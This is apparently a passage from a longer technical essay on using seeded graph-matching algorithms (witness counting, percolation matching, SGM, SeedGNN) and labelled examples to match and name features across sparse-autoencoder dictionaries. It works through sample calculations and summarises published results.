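*Near-Quadratic Error-Free Graph Matching above Otter's Threshold* (Cheng, Wang and Ying, 2026) gives the current state of the art, an algorithm that matches two graphs without anchors in about n² time for every fixed s above 0.58. An earlier algorithm covered the same range, but the exponent in its proven running-time bound grew without limit as s approached 0.58. The new algorithm recovers every match if nps² is at least slightly more than log n and the average degree grows no faster than a power of log n.

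The method first compares the trees that branch out from the neighbours of two candidate features. For each pair of trees, it estimates how much more probable they would be under a true match than if they were unrelated. It accepts a candidate pair only if five separate pairs of neighbours pass this test. An earlier method required three, which allowed a small share of wrong matches. If five pairs of neighbours passed for a wrong match, that would imply a small cluster of edges with at least two cycles, which sparse random graphs almost never have. The accepted matches are therefore all correct with high probability, and Cheng and colleagues use them as anchors to name the remaining features.

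A random graph above the information limit would therefore need no human-verified anchors at s = 0.8, or even at 0.60, the value for the two invented dictionaries earlier. Real feature graphs are riskier because features that share a topic form many short cycles, and the guarantee against wrong matches depends on such cycles being rare. An estimate of 0.60 is also close to the threshold, so a modest overestimate of s could make a hard problem look easy.

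### Counting witnesses

A simple way to use anchors is to count the witnesses for each candidate pair. A witness is an anchor with an edge to the pair's first feature in the reference and to its second feature in the target.

For a true pair, an anchor is a witness if the parent graph has an edge between the anchor and the pair's node, with probability p, and both copies keep that edge, with probability s². With m anchors, a true pair has mps² witnesses on average. For a false pair, the two edges to the anchor correspond to different edges in the parent graph. Each exists and survives with probability ps, so a false pair has mp²s² witnesses on average. The average for a true pair is therefore 1/p times as high, whatever the value of s, or 100 times as high when p = 0.01.

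Picking the candidate with the most witnesses for each feature separately can give two features the same counterpart. Choosing the one-to-one naming with the most witnesses in total avoids this. Lyzinski and colleagues arrive at the same procedure by minimising disagreements only on edges between anchors and other features. Those disagreements equal the number of such edges in the reference, plus the number in the target, minus twice the total number of witnesses. The first two numbers don't depend on the naming, so minimising disagreements maximises witnesses. Finding this naming is again a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves in time proportional to the cube of the number of unnamed features.

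The anchors needed for this method follow from the same reasoning as the information limit. A feature without a single witness for its true match can't be named from anchor edges, except by elimination. The expected number of such features is (n − m)(1 − ps²)ᵐ, which falls below 1 when mps² exceeds about log(n − m). Wang and colleagues confirm that this is the right threshold for sparse graphs if the algorithm uses only edges to anchors. Above it, the Hungarian algorithm recovers everything with high probability, and below it no algorithm can. The number of anchors is therefore about

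m ≈ log(n − m) / (ps²).

Lyzinski and colleagues proved the often-quoted result that a number of anchors proportional to log n is enough. Their theorem assumes that the density and the correlation between corresponding edges both stay between fixed bounds, away from 0 and 1, as the graphs grow. Under that assumption, the procedure almost surely finds the true naming if the number of anchors exceeds some constant times log(n − m). If the number is below a smaller constant times log(n − m), the expected number of false namings that fit better than the true one goes to infinity. The theorem does not give values for the constants, which depend on the bounds.

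In dense graphs, the number of anchors needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, because each anchor splits the remaining features into neighbours and non-neighbours. If every feature had an edge to half the anchors and nothing were lost in copying, each anchor would provide one bit of information, so telling 16,384 features apart would take at least 14 anchors. At a density of 0.01, most features are non-neighbours of any given anchor, so each anchor provides only about 0.08 bits. Telling the features apart would then take at least 173 anchors, even with perfect copies. In practice it would take nearly a thousand, because with fewer anchors some features would have no edge to any of them.

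Korula and Lattanzi give a sufficient condition with an explicit constant. In the notation used here, it is roughly

mps² ≥ 24 log n, with p below 1/6.

Under this condition, with high probability, every true pair has at least half its expected number of witnesses and every false pair has at most that many, so a single cut-off separates them. The 24 comes from the proof's use of the Chernoff bound, by which a count with expected value E falls below E/2 with probability at most e^(−E/8). There are about n² pairs, so Korula and Lattanzi keep the probability of each failure to at most 1/n³, which requires E = 8 × 3 log n = 24 log n.

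Wang and colleagues show that a few anchors can help a lot when the algorithm also uses edges between unnamed features. If the graphs are slightly above the information limit and mps² is only 0.1 log n, one of their algorithms finds every match in polynomial time for any fixed s, even one far below Otter's threshold. It first accepts pairs with unusually many witnesses, then uses those pairs as additional anchors to match the rest.

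In simulations and tests on brain networks, Lyzinski and colleagues found that using all the edges often gave better matches than witness counting alone, but noise in the edges between unnamed features sometimes made the matches worse.

### A dictionary of 16,384 features

Suppose each dictionary has 16,384 features, with p = 0.01 and s = 0.8. The shared graph then has an average degree of about 105, more than ten times log n, so the expected number of isolated features is practically zero. The information limit would become a problem only if s fell to about 0.24.

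With 1,500 anchors, or 9% of the dictionary, the expected number of witnesses is 9.6 for a true pair and about 0.1 for a false pair. Roughly one of the 14,884 remaining features has no witness for its true match.

The published constants give very different answers for the same dictionary:

| Basis for the number | Anchors |
|---|---|
| Constant of 300 in Mossel and Xu's theorem for dense graphs | 455,000 |
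| Constant of 24 in Korula and Lattanzi's theorem | 36,400 |
| Korula and Lattanzi's cut-off for true pairs, computed without the Chernoff bound | 7,000 |
| About one feature without a witness | 1,500 |

The first two numbers exceed the size of the dictionary, so these theorems guarantee nothing here. The third is the number of anchors at which only about one true pair would fall below half its expected count, calculated from the exact distribution of witness counts. Most of the gap between 36,400 and 7,000 therefore comes from the inequality. The remaining reduction to 1,500 comes from comparing candidates with one another instead of using a fixed cut-off.

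The optimistic results also don't apply at this size. The condition mps² = 0.1 log n corresponds to about 152 anchors. The cut-off in Wang and colleagues' proof would then be about 6.3 witnesses, while a true pair would have only one on average, so the first step would accept almost no pairs. With the proof's settings, a typical true pair passes the cut-off only when p is below about 10⁻¹³, which would require a graph with more than 10¹⁴ features.

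Korula and Lattanzi also have a result for sparser graphs, where false pairs almost never have three witnesses, so a cut-off of three prevents errors. In this example, about 30,000 of the 220 million false pairs would have three or more. These do little harm when the true match has more witnesses, but about 56 features would have two or fewer for their true match. A feature with two would typically have about eight wrong candidates with at least as many. Choosing the best overall naming resolves most of these cases, because the wrong candidates usually have far more witnesses for their own true matches.

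If a wrong label is worse than a missing one, a higher cut-off may be better. Requiring six witnesses would leave about 1,240 features unnamed, but on average only 0.2 false pairs in the whole dictionary would pass. This calculation assumes independent edges, and false pairs within a topic would probably have far more witnesses than it predicts.

Features with few edges are also more likely to have no witness. In this example, a feature has an average of 164 edges in the parent graph. One with only 20 would have about a 30% chance of no witness, even though the expected number for an average feature is nearly ten. A random sample of 1,500 anchors is therefore a poor way to name rare features, and an anchor that shares an edge with such a feature is much more useful than one elsewhere.

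The estimate of 1,500 is also very sensitive to p and s. For the same dictionary size, the number of anchors that leaves about one feature without a witness is:

| p | s | Shared degree | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 105 | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 59 | 2,600 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 26 | 5,800 |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 10.5 | 12,800 |

In the last row, the graphs are still above the information limit, but witness counting would need anchors for 78% of the dictionary. Methods that use more than direct neighbours are most useful in graphs this sparse.

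The effect of a larger dictionary depends on whether p or the number of neighbours per feature stays constant. If the dictionary doubles and p remains 0.01, the number of anchors rises only from 1,500 to about 1,600, consistent with logarithmic growth. If each feature keeps the same number of neighbours, p halves and the number of anchors rises to about 3,200. For a dictionary of 34 million features, a constant p gives about 2,700 anchors, but each feature would need some 218,000 shared neighbours. With 105 shared neighbours per feature, witness counting would take about 5.6 million anchors. The claim that log n anchors are enough is therefore safe only if the number of neighbours per feature grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

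At n = 16,384, it is unclear which theorems apply. Each graph has an average degree of about 131, which is roughly n^0.5 and also roughly (log n)^2.1. The first reading would put the graph in the dense regime, where Cheng and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm that needs no anchors for any fixed s, and the second would put it in the sparse regime, where the problem appears to be hard below s = 0.58. The regimes are defined only for a sequence of growing graphs, but a practitioner has one dictionary. The theorems describe how the number of anchors scales with n, p and s, but the practitioner has to find the number needed for this dictionary by direct calculation or by trial matchings on its graph.

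## Spreading labels from the anchors to the other features

Witness counting uses evidence only from anchors that people have verified. But once it has named a feature, that feature can serve as another anchor. Algorithms that reuse named features this way may need a few hundred verified anchors or fewer for the dictionary of 16,384 features with p = 0.01 and s = 0.8, compared with about 1,500 for witness counting. However, if they name a feature incorrectly, using it as an anchor can lead to more errors.

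### Percolation matching

Yartseva and Grossglauser (2013), in *On the Performance of Percolation Graph Matching*, analysed a very simple algorithm of this kind. Its only setting is a threshold r, the number of witnesses a pair needs:

1. Put the anchors on a list of accepted pairs, and give every other candidate pair a count of zero.
2. Take an unused pair from the list. Find the neighbours of its reference feature and the neighbours of its target feature, and add 1 to the count of every pair that combines one of each.
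3. Accept any candidate pair whose count has reached r, unless one of its features already has a partner.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has no unused pairs.

Each candidate pair's count is its number of witnesses, with accepted pairs treated as anchors. In the example, a feature has about 131 neighbours in each graph, so each accepted pair adds one witness to each of about 17,000 candidate pairs. A full run takes about 280 million additions, which is little work for an ordinary computer.

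Yartseva and Grossglauser proved that the result changes abruptly at a critical number of anchors. This happens because very few candidate pairs are just one witness short of r at first, so each newly used pair leads to less than one further match on average. As witnesses accumulate, more candidates are one short. There must be enough anchors to continue the process until each used pair leads to more than one further match on average, after which the process sustains itself.

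To find the critical number, suppose the algorithm has used t correct pairs. A true pair then has at least r witnesses with probability about (tps²)ʳ/r!, as long as tps² is small. With m anchors, the list therefore contains about

m + n(tps²)ʳ/r!

accepted pairs, and the process stops if t catches up with this number. The danger is greatest when each used pair leads to exactly one new match, which happens at

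t* = ((r − 1)! / (n(ps²)ʳ))^(1/(r − 1)).

By that point the algorithm has found t*/r pairs itself, so the anchors must supply the rest:

m* = (1 − 1/r) t*.

This agrees with the formula that Chiasserini, Garetto and Leonardi (2014), in *De-anonymizing scale-free social networks by percolation graph matching*, take from Yartseva and Grossglauser's theorem. In the example with r = 4, t* is about 60, made up of 45 anchors and 15 further matches.

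The formula is slightly too optimistic because (tps²)ʳ/r! overstates the chance of r witnesses unless tps² is very small. The third column of this table uses the exact distribution of witness counts instead. The last column gives the expected number of false pairs with r witnesses when half the true pairs have that many, assuming all the pairs used so far are correct.

| r | Critical number, formula | Critical number, exact distribution | False pairs with r witnesses |
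|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 16 | 840 |
| 4 | 45 | 52 | 20 |
| 5 | 86 | 104 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 292 | 410 | practically 0 |

With r = 4, 40 anchors would produce only about three more matches before the process stopped, while 60 would usually produce matches for almost the whole dictionary. Anyone who stops verifying at 40 could easily conclude that the graphs don't match. Chance also matters with numbers this small, so it makes sense to collect well over the critical number of anchors.

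The theorem doesn't cover the first three rows. It requires r to be at least 4 and p to be no more than n^(−4/r), which keeps false pairs from reaching the threshold. With p = 0.01 and 16,384 features, r must be at least 9. About 410 anchors is therefore a more cautious figure than 45, though the theorem is about growing graphs and doesn't guarantee a result for a single dictionary.

Percolation saves more anchors in sparser graphs. With p = 0.001 and s = 0.8, witness counting needs about 12,800 anchors, while percolation with r = 4 needs about 970 by the formula and 1,400 by the exact distribution. However, about 117 features in that graph have fewer than four shared neighbours, so no number of anchors elsewhere could give them four witnesses.

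### What a low threshold costs

In *iGraphMatch*, a software package for graph matching, Qiao and Sussman (2021) describe r as a trade-off between the number of matches and their quality. A low r lets in more false pairs, and a high r may stop the process early. At r = 2, the formula gives a critical number below one, but a pair can't have two witnesses until there are at least two anchors. By the time half the true pairs had two witnesses, about 37,000 false pairs would have them too.

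In a random graph, most false pairs that reach the threshold do no harm. When s = 0.8, an edge that supports a false match for a feature has an 80% chance of also supporting its true match, so the true pair usually reaches r first and step 3 rejects the false one. This protection is weakest at the start, when few features have partners. Singhal, Cullina and Kiyavash (2017), in *Significance of Side Information in the Graph Matching Problem*, note that percolation algorithms tend to make more errors at the beginning.

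An early error is also damaging. A correct match adds a witness to about 105 true pairs. A false match adds a witness to the same total number of candidate pairs as a correct one, but on average only one of those pairs is true. It also permanently takes away the correct partners of two features, because the algorithm never revises a match.

In a random graph, the witnesses from a false match are scattered, so they seldom lead to another error. But they can lead to more errors when the graph has parallel arms, like those in the earlier six-feature example. If an algorithm wrongly matches "unit tests" to the target's "security flaws", that match becomes a witness for pairing "test reports" with "buffer overflows". Every later match along the arm then looks well supported.

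Topics cause a similar problem. *Impact of Clustering on the Performance of Network De-anonymization*, by Chiasserini, Garetto and Leonardi (2015), shows that percolation depends heavily on clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to be neighbours of one another. According to Singhal and colleagues, its experiments suggest that clustering can reduce the number of anchors needed in graphs where edges join nodes close together in space.

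But clustering can produce many more false candidates. For example, an invented topic might have 200 features, with 30% of pairs joined by an edge in the parent graph and s = 0.8 again. After 20 correct matches within the topic, about 100 of the other 180 true pairs would have at least four witnesses, but so would about 820 false pairs. A fixed threshold of four would therefore be a poor choice. True pairs still have over three times as many witnesses on average as false pairs, so it helps to accept the pair with the most witnesses first, as Qiao and Sussman's version does.

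Knowing each feature's broad topic in both dictionaries would also help, because it would rule out all pairs from different topics. Singhal and colleagues proved that r = 2 is then enough to match almost all nodes correctly if the number of groups grows faster than (log n)², which is 94 for this dictionary. Their proof assumes sparse graphs with equal groups. In their experiments, knowing the groups of only some nodes also helped, especially when there were few anchors or the graphs were weakly correlated. Automatic descriptions are probably good enough to sort many features into broad topics, even if they are too unreliable to serve as anchors.

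If the process stalls, a variant called ExpandWhenStuck continues from uncertain pairs, which relies on percolation's tolerance of some wrong anchors.

### Looking beyond direct neighbours

Another way to get more information from each anchor is to count anchors several edges away. A feature has about (nps²)^ℓ features at distance ℓ in the shared graph, as long as that number is small compared with n. In the sparse example with p = 0.001, this gives about 10 features at distance one and 110 at distance two. Two unrelated features would share only about two features at distance two. With around 1,450 anchors, an average true pair would have nearly ten witnesses at that distance, though features with few neighbours would have far fewer.

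The method is less useful in the denser example with p = 0.01, where about 65% of the dictionary is within two edges of any given feature. About 54% of the anchors would be witnesses for a true pair and about 42% for a false pair, so the second step makes the two kinds of pair harder to tell apart.

Even in sparse graphs, two features that are neighbours have similar surroundings, so an algorithm can easily confuse them. Mossel and Xu deal with this by comparing the features' neighbours. For a candidate pair, they remove both features from the graphs, then pair each neighbour of the first with each neighbour of the second and count the anchors within a set distance of both. They accept the candidate only if enough of these neighbour pairs have high counts, which means at least four pairs when there are 16,384 features.

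Mossel and Xu also show that a number of anchors proportional to log n is enough when the average degree of the parent graph is bn^(1/k), where k is a whole number and b is a constant. The features within k steps then make up roughly (bs²)ᵏ of the dictionary, however large it is. The same share of the anchors can therefore act as witnesses for a true pair, so a constant times log n anchors can tell all the features apart.

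That constant is enormous. The theorem requires

m ≥ 300 log n / (bs²)ᵏ, with b no more than s/(16(2 − s)²).

For s = 0.8, b can be at most 0.035. With k = 2, the number of anchors is then at least 607,500 log n, or about 5.9 million for a dictionary of 16,384 features. The limit on b also restricts the average degree to at most 4.4 at this size, but exact recovery requires about 15, so no such dictionary with s = 0.8 could satisfy both conditions. The earlier figure of 455,000 anchors for p = 0.01 came from the version of the theorem that uses only direct neighbours.

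Their results for sparse graphs don't help either. One requires about n^(1/2 + 3ε) anchors, where ε is a positive constant, and its proof needs 2/ε separate paths from each well-connected feature to the anchors. Each path has to start at a different shared neighbour, and in the graph with p = 0.001 a feature has only about 10 of these. So ε must be at least 0.19, and the number of anchors required would exceed the number of features. The other result applies only if the average degree is at most n^(1/6), or about 5, but the average degree in this graph is 16.

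These calculations show only that the proofs are too loose for a dictionary of this size. *SeedGNN* (Yu, Xu and Lin, 2023) compared several algorithms on random graphs with 500 nodes and s = 0.8. The best existing method at p = 0.01 repeatedly compared neighbourhoods two steps out, while the best at p = 0.2 was an optimisation method called SGM.

### Optimisation with the anchors held fixed

Fishkind and colleagues developed seeded graph matching (SGM), which considers all the unnamed features together and can revise any tentative match before choosing final partners. It keeps a table of weights, P, in which each row shows how one reference feature's weight is divided among the target features. Every row and column adds up to 1. The anchors stay fixed throughout.

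1. Start with equal weights for all candidates.
2. Score each candidate pair by counting its witnesses among the anchors and adding the weighted number of witnesses among the unnamed pairs. In symbols, the scores are A₂₁B₂₁ᵀ + A₂₂PB₂₂, where A₂₁ and B₂₁ hold the edges between unnamed features and anchors, and A₂₂ and B₂₂ hold the edges among unnamed features.
3. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one naming with the highest total score.
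4. Move P towards that naming, stopping at the point on the way where the edges of the two graphs agree best.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until P settles or after 20 rounds, then choose the one-to-one naming closest to P.

In the first round, the weights carry no information, so the second part of the score depends only on how many neighbours the two features have. The rest of the evidence comes from the anchors, and later rounds spread it through the edges between unnamed features.

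SGM can get stuck at a naming that no small change improves, and a few anchors make this less likely. Fishkind and colleagues tested SGM on 50 pairs of graphs small enough that other methods could find the best possible naming. SGM found the best naming for all 50 pairs when it had two anchors, and for 23 pairs when it had none.

On real networks, SGM's accuracy depended heavily on how closely the two graphs corresponded. Fishkind and colleagues used the links between articles to match 1,382 English Wikipedia articles to their French counterparts. SGM got about 1% right without anchors, and more than half of the remaining articles right with 50 anchors. That share fell to about 20% when they used only the 1,323 French articles in the largest connected part of the network, which left 59 English articles without a counterpart. This drop is a concern for SAE dictionaries, where a much larger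 share of features may have no counterpart.

A second test used the 279 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, with electrical connections as edges in one graph and chemical connections in the other. Even with 200 anchors, SGM matched only about 16% of the remaining neurons correctly, because the two graphs had so little in common. It was much better at matching neurons to others of the same class, such as motor neurons.

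SGM can also produce a ranked list of candidates. Fishkind and colleagues ran it repeatedly from random starting weights and ranked each node's possible partners by how often the runs chose them. They tried this on two weeks of emails among 184 employees of the energy company Enron. A single run with 140 anchors matched about 65% of the remaining employees correctly. With five anchors and 50 runs, the correct partner was among the top 20 candidates for about 80% of the remaining employees. For an important feature, an expert could check 20 candidates instead of searching the whole dictionary, and each confirmed match would be a new anchor.

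For one-to-one namings, minimising the squared size of AP − PB is the same as maximising the number of shared edges, but with fractional weights the two problems differ. The minimisation problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find its best solution. The maximisation problem, which SGM uses, is indefinite, so it can have many local optima, and the result depends on where the search begins.

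Lyzinski, Fishkind, Fiori and colleagues (2016) proved in *Graph Matching: Relax at Your Own Risk* that the true naming is almost never the solution of the convex problem unless the graphs are identical. They also proved that, for sufficiently correlated graphs, it is almost always the solution of the indefinite problem, which is harder to solve.

In experiments on graphs with 150 nodes and no anchors, the convex method did better than the indefinite method started from equal weights. With five anchors, the indefinite method did better. A few anchors apparently guide its search well enough for it to benefit from its better objective. These graphs had edge densities between 0.1 and 0.9, so the results don't show how many anchors a feature graph with a density of 0.01 would need.

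Combining the two methods also helped with the Wikipedia articles but did little for the worm's neurons. Without anchors, starting the indefinite search from the convex solution matched 477 articles correctly, compared with 97 for the convex method alone and 30 for the indefinite search from equal weights. For the worm, the combination found a naming that fitted the edges better than the true one but named only 5 of 253 neurons correctly.

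The main obstacle to using SGM on a large dictionary is its running time, which grows with the cube of the number of unnamed features. The largest graphs in Fishkind and colleagues' timing tests had 900 unnamed nodes, and a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 6,000 times as long to match. SGM is better suited to a few thousand features, perhaps those from one topic, and percolation to the full dictionary.

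### Networks with hubs

Most of the theory so far assumes that features have similar numbers of neighbours. In many real networks, a few hubs have very many neighbours and most nodes have few. Graphs of SAE features may also have this structure, because the features fire at very different rates.

Hubs make labels easier to spread, because one hub can be a witness for many pairs. Chiasserini and colleagues studied random graphs in which the number of nodes with degree d falls roughly as d^(−β), with β between 2 and 3. They proved that slightly more than √n randomly chosen anchors are enough to match most nodes. If one can choose anchors by their degree, n^ε are enough, for any ε above zero. The number of edges between the anchors and the rest of the graph matters most.

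The algorithm first percolates among nodes with high but not extreme degrees, then uses those matches to match nodes with about half the degree, and continues downwards. It leaves the largest hubs until the end because they have so many neighbours in common that false pairs of hubs can easily collect enough witnesses. By then, there are many matched nodes of lower degree to tell the hubs apart.

Simple witness counts are misleading in such graphs. In the slides for *Seeded Graph Matching: The Power of Multi-hops*, Xu gives an example in which a true pair with few neighbours has one witness and a false pair of hubs has three. Xu's method, developed with Yu and Lin, searches only paths that avoid the largest hubs. It matches a constant fraction of the n nodes using a number of randomly chosen anchors that grows only as a power of log n. With 1% of the nodes as anchors, it was the most accurate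 of the methods compared on an Internet router network of about 10,000 nodes, recorded on nine days.

For an SAE dictionary, well-connected features are therefore good anchors for starting percolation, provided their labels are reliable. They help less with features that have few connections. Chiasserini and colleagues note that when the average degree stays constant as the graph grows, percolation leaves a fixed fraction of nodes unmatched, because those nodes have fewer than r neighbours in one of the graphs. A rare feature may therefore need its own label even if almost all the others can be labelled by percolation.

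### Learning how to match

All these methods require someone to choose thresholds or distances. SeedGNN learns such choices from pairs of graphs whose true matching is known. It is a graph neural network, which repeatedly combines information from neighbouring nodes. It gives each candidate pair a set of numbers and updates them in six layers. Each layer adds together the numbers from neighbouring pairs, so successive layers in effect count witnesses at increasing distances. The layer then uses the Hungarian algorithm to pick likely matches and passes these to the next layer as new anchors, along with a confidence score. Unlike percolation, SeedGNN can correct an early mistake in a later layer.

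Yu and colleagues trained SeedGNN on 100 pairs of random graphs with 100 nodes each and ten pairs of Facebook networks. It outperformed the other methods overall on random graphs with 500 nodes, and did about as well as SGM on Facebook networks. Accuracy on the Facebook networks levelled off at around 80%, partly because about 15% of the nodes had no shared neighbours. In a harder test, SeedGNN matched points on three-dimensional shapes in different poses, a type of graph that wasn't in its training data. With 1% of the points as anchors, it matched 43% correctly. Three methods that learn only from the anchors of the pair being matched correctly matched 3% to 4%.

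Features from two SAE training runs on the same layer, paired by cosine similarity, could provide suitable training data. Memory would be a problem, because SeedGNN stores numbers for every candidate pair. Two dictionaries of 16,384 features have 268 million pairs, and with 16 numbers per pair, a single layer would take up about 17 gigabytes. With 34 million features in each dictionary, there would be more than 10¹⁵ pairs, so one would first have to narrow down the candidates for each feature.

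## Using labelled examples instead of labelled features

The methods so far start from anchors, and each anchor requires someone who has studied a particular feature closely enough to vouch for it. People more often label inputs. A security engineer can mark a hundred code snippets as containing a buffer overflow or not without knowing what an SAE is. Retraining the SAE makes a label on target feature 812 useless, but the same hundred snippets can still be used to find the buffer-overflow feature in the new dictionary or to help fit a map between two models.

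### How examples point to a feature

The simplest procedure is to run the marked texts through the model and its SAE and look for the feature whose activity matches the marks. Suppose a typical unrelated feature fires somewhere in 10% of texts. The chance that it fires in all of five texts about buffer overflows is one in 100,000, so in a dictionary of 16,384 features, the expected number of unrelated features that fire in all five is only about 0.16. But the features for "source code" and "security flaws" would also fire in all five, and adding more positive examples would not exclude them. Only negative examples can, such as code without a flaw for the first feature and a report of a flaw unrelated to memory for the second.

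In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove a theorem about this kind of comparison. Their learner receives examples sorted into classes, such as pictures of sharks and turtles, with no information about the underlying concepts. If the data are varied enough, it can separate the concepts that only sharks have from all those that turtles have, and vice versa. Separating every concept that differs between classes requires "structural diversity", which means that for each concept there is a set of classes in which exactly one class has that concept and the others together have all the remaining concepts. For buffer overflows, the negative examples would together have to contain everything else that varies across the texts.

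The condition fails for dog breeds that all bark and have fur, because comparing breeds can't distinguish barking from fur. Concepts that differ between two classes can still be identified even if other concepts don't differ. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it helps with choosing examples but not with deciding how many to collect.

### A theorem with a label count

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove how many labelled examples are enough under stronger assumptions. They start from a representation that has already separated the underlying variables, and each concept must depend on exactly one of them. With SAE features as the variables, the method works as follows:

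1. Give each of L example inputs a score for every concept of interest.
2. For each concept, fit a regression that predicts its scores from all n features at once, with a penalty that pushes most features' coefficients to zero.
3. Assign concepts to features one to one so that the total size of the chosen coefficients is as large as possible.

The regression can use q coefficients per feature, which lets it fit curves as well as straight lines. The penalty, called the group lasso, then keeps or drops a feature's coefficients together. For a list of scores y, step 2 minimises

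(1/L)‖y − Φw‖² + λ√q (‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖ + … + ‖wₙ‖),

where Φ contains the feature values, wⱼ contains the coefficients of feature j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Step 3 is a linear assignment problem, like witness counting. It matters only when there are several concepts, since it stops two of them from ending up with the same feature.

Suppose the scores equal the true feature's contribution, with coefficients of length |w|, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The method then assigns every concept correctly with probability at least 1 − δ if

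L > 256 c² (σ/|w|)² (q + √(8qΛ) + 8Λ), where Λ = log(n/δ).

The proof keeps the error in every feature's coefficients below |w|/2, so the true feature's coefficients stay longer than |w|/2 and all the others stay shorter. The factor c depends on ρ, the strongest correlation between any two features in the labelled examples. Fokkema and colleagues require ρ to be at most 1/(14a) for some a above 1. With one coefficient per feature, this gives

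c = 1 + 48ρ/(1 − 14ρ),

which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1/14, or about 0.071.

The size of the dictionary affects only Λ. With a failure probability of 0.01, Λ is 14.3 for 16,384 features and 18.5 for 1,048,576, so making the dictionary 64 times as large raises Λ by only 29%. By contrast, for witness counting with a fixed number of neighbours per feature, the number of anchors grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

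The constants are still large. If the true feature explains half the variance of the scores, the theorem requires about 32,300 labelled examples when there are 16,384 uncorrelated features. If the strongest correlation is 0.05, c is 9 and the theorem requires 81 times as many examples, or about 2.6 million.

### Well-separated features need fewer labels

In experiments, Fokkema and colleagues needed far fewer labels. They used artificial data in which a random neural network scrambles ten variables, and two existing methods, DMS-VAE and iVAE, that learn to unscramble them. This table gives the average share of variables that the linear version of their estimator matched incorrectly over 50 runs:

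| Labelled examples | DMS-VAE | iVAE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 56% |
| 20 | 0% | 41% |
| 100 | 0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

The estimator is the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the representations. With plenty of labels, a variable in the DMS-VAE representation explained 77% of the variance of its true counterpart on average, compared with 28% for iVAE. If all the unexplained variance were noise, iVAE would need about nine times as many labels according to the theorem. In practice it needed closer to a hundred times as many, taking 1,000 labels to reach about the same error as DMS-VAE did with 10. Presumably the iVAE variables are also mixed with one another, which the theorem assumes does not happen. When a dictionary separates features poorly, training a better one may therefore save more work than any improvement in the labelling.

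A method can separate variables well on one kind of data and badly on another. On computer-generated images of objects, iVAE's error fell to zero by 100 labels. The error also depends on the type of regression. On the ten artificial variables, iVAE still had a 12% error at 1,000 labels when the regression fitted flexible curves instead of straight lines, because curves have more coefficients to estimate.

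### Are SAE features weakly correlated?

The limit of 0.071 applies to every pair of features, and SAE features are unlikely to meet it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that most feature directions in standard SAEs are nearly perpendicular to each other. But the theorem concerns activations, and two features with perpendicular directions can still fire together all the time, so the near-right angles don't show that the features are independent.

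A rough calculation shows how strict the correlation limit of 0.071 is. If features are simply on or off, two that each fire on 0.44% of tokens, the average for stable features in GPT-2, exceed the limit once about 7.5% of one feature's firings coincide with the other's. If a pitching feature fires only when a general baseball feature does, their correlation is about the square root of the share of baseball firings that involve pitching. That share would have to be below about one in 200 to stay within the limit.

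Researchers have found many such relations. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures correlations between the features of a TopK SAE and uses the correlated pairs to test a new design. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes groups of features that consistently fire together because they represent one concept as a group. Features also occur together across whole documents, and *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this to search for unexpected associations, such as one between mathematics and hope in a collection of training conversations. A dictionary that met the limit would have only weak edges in a graph of joint firing, so this theorem suits dictionaries that are poorly suited to graph matching.

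Correlation can also distort the features an SAE learns. In toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), one true feature was correlated with four others. The SAE's directions for those four then included a component of the first feature, with the same sign as the correlation. There was no mixing when the features were uncorrelated. Mixing means that a concept no longer depends on a single SAE feature, so the theorem's central assumption also fails.

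In simulations, Fokkema and colleagues found that the method had low error even when the variables were much more correlated than the theorem allows. Their result with 20 labels also falls outside the theorem, because independent variables typically have chance correlations of around 0.2 in a sample of 20. With 16,384 independent features, it would take roughly 6,600 examples to bring every chance correlation below 0.071. The theorem therefore can't guarantee anything for a small labelled set and a large dictionary, even if the features are independent.

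However, only correlations within the labelled examples matter, and the person collecting the examples can partly control those correlations. Adding texts about baseball that never mention pitching lowers the correlation between the baseball and pitching features. These texts are also the negative examples needed to tell the two features apart.

### Detecting a concept without naming a feature

Someone who only wants to detect buffer overflows could skip the dictionary and train a simple classifier, called a probe, directly on the model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features make this easier. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on the front page, and ran most of their experiments on Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation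 differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%. At each setting, they used validation data to pick the best classifier, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance when labels were scarce or unbalanced. In a direct comparison with up to half the labels flipped at random, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

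These tests measure detection, but they also show how labelled examples can single out the wrong feature. One feature recognised English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Another feature separated ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop, so adding more examples from it, however many, would not have revealed the mistake.

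Errors in the labels can be less harmful than this. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that often disagreed with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the feature was often right. A vote among three language models put the share of wrong labels at 25%. If errors are random and the two classes are equally common, mislabelling a share f of the examples multiplies the difference between the class averages by 1 − 2f. Detecting the difference then takes about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many examples, or four times as many when f is 25%. Errors that follow a pattern, like the full stops, don't average out.

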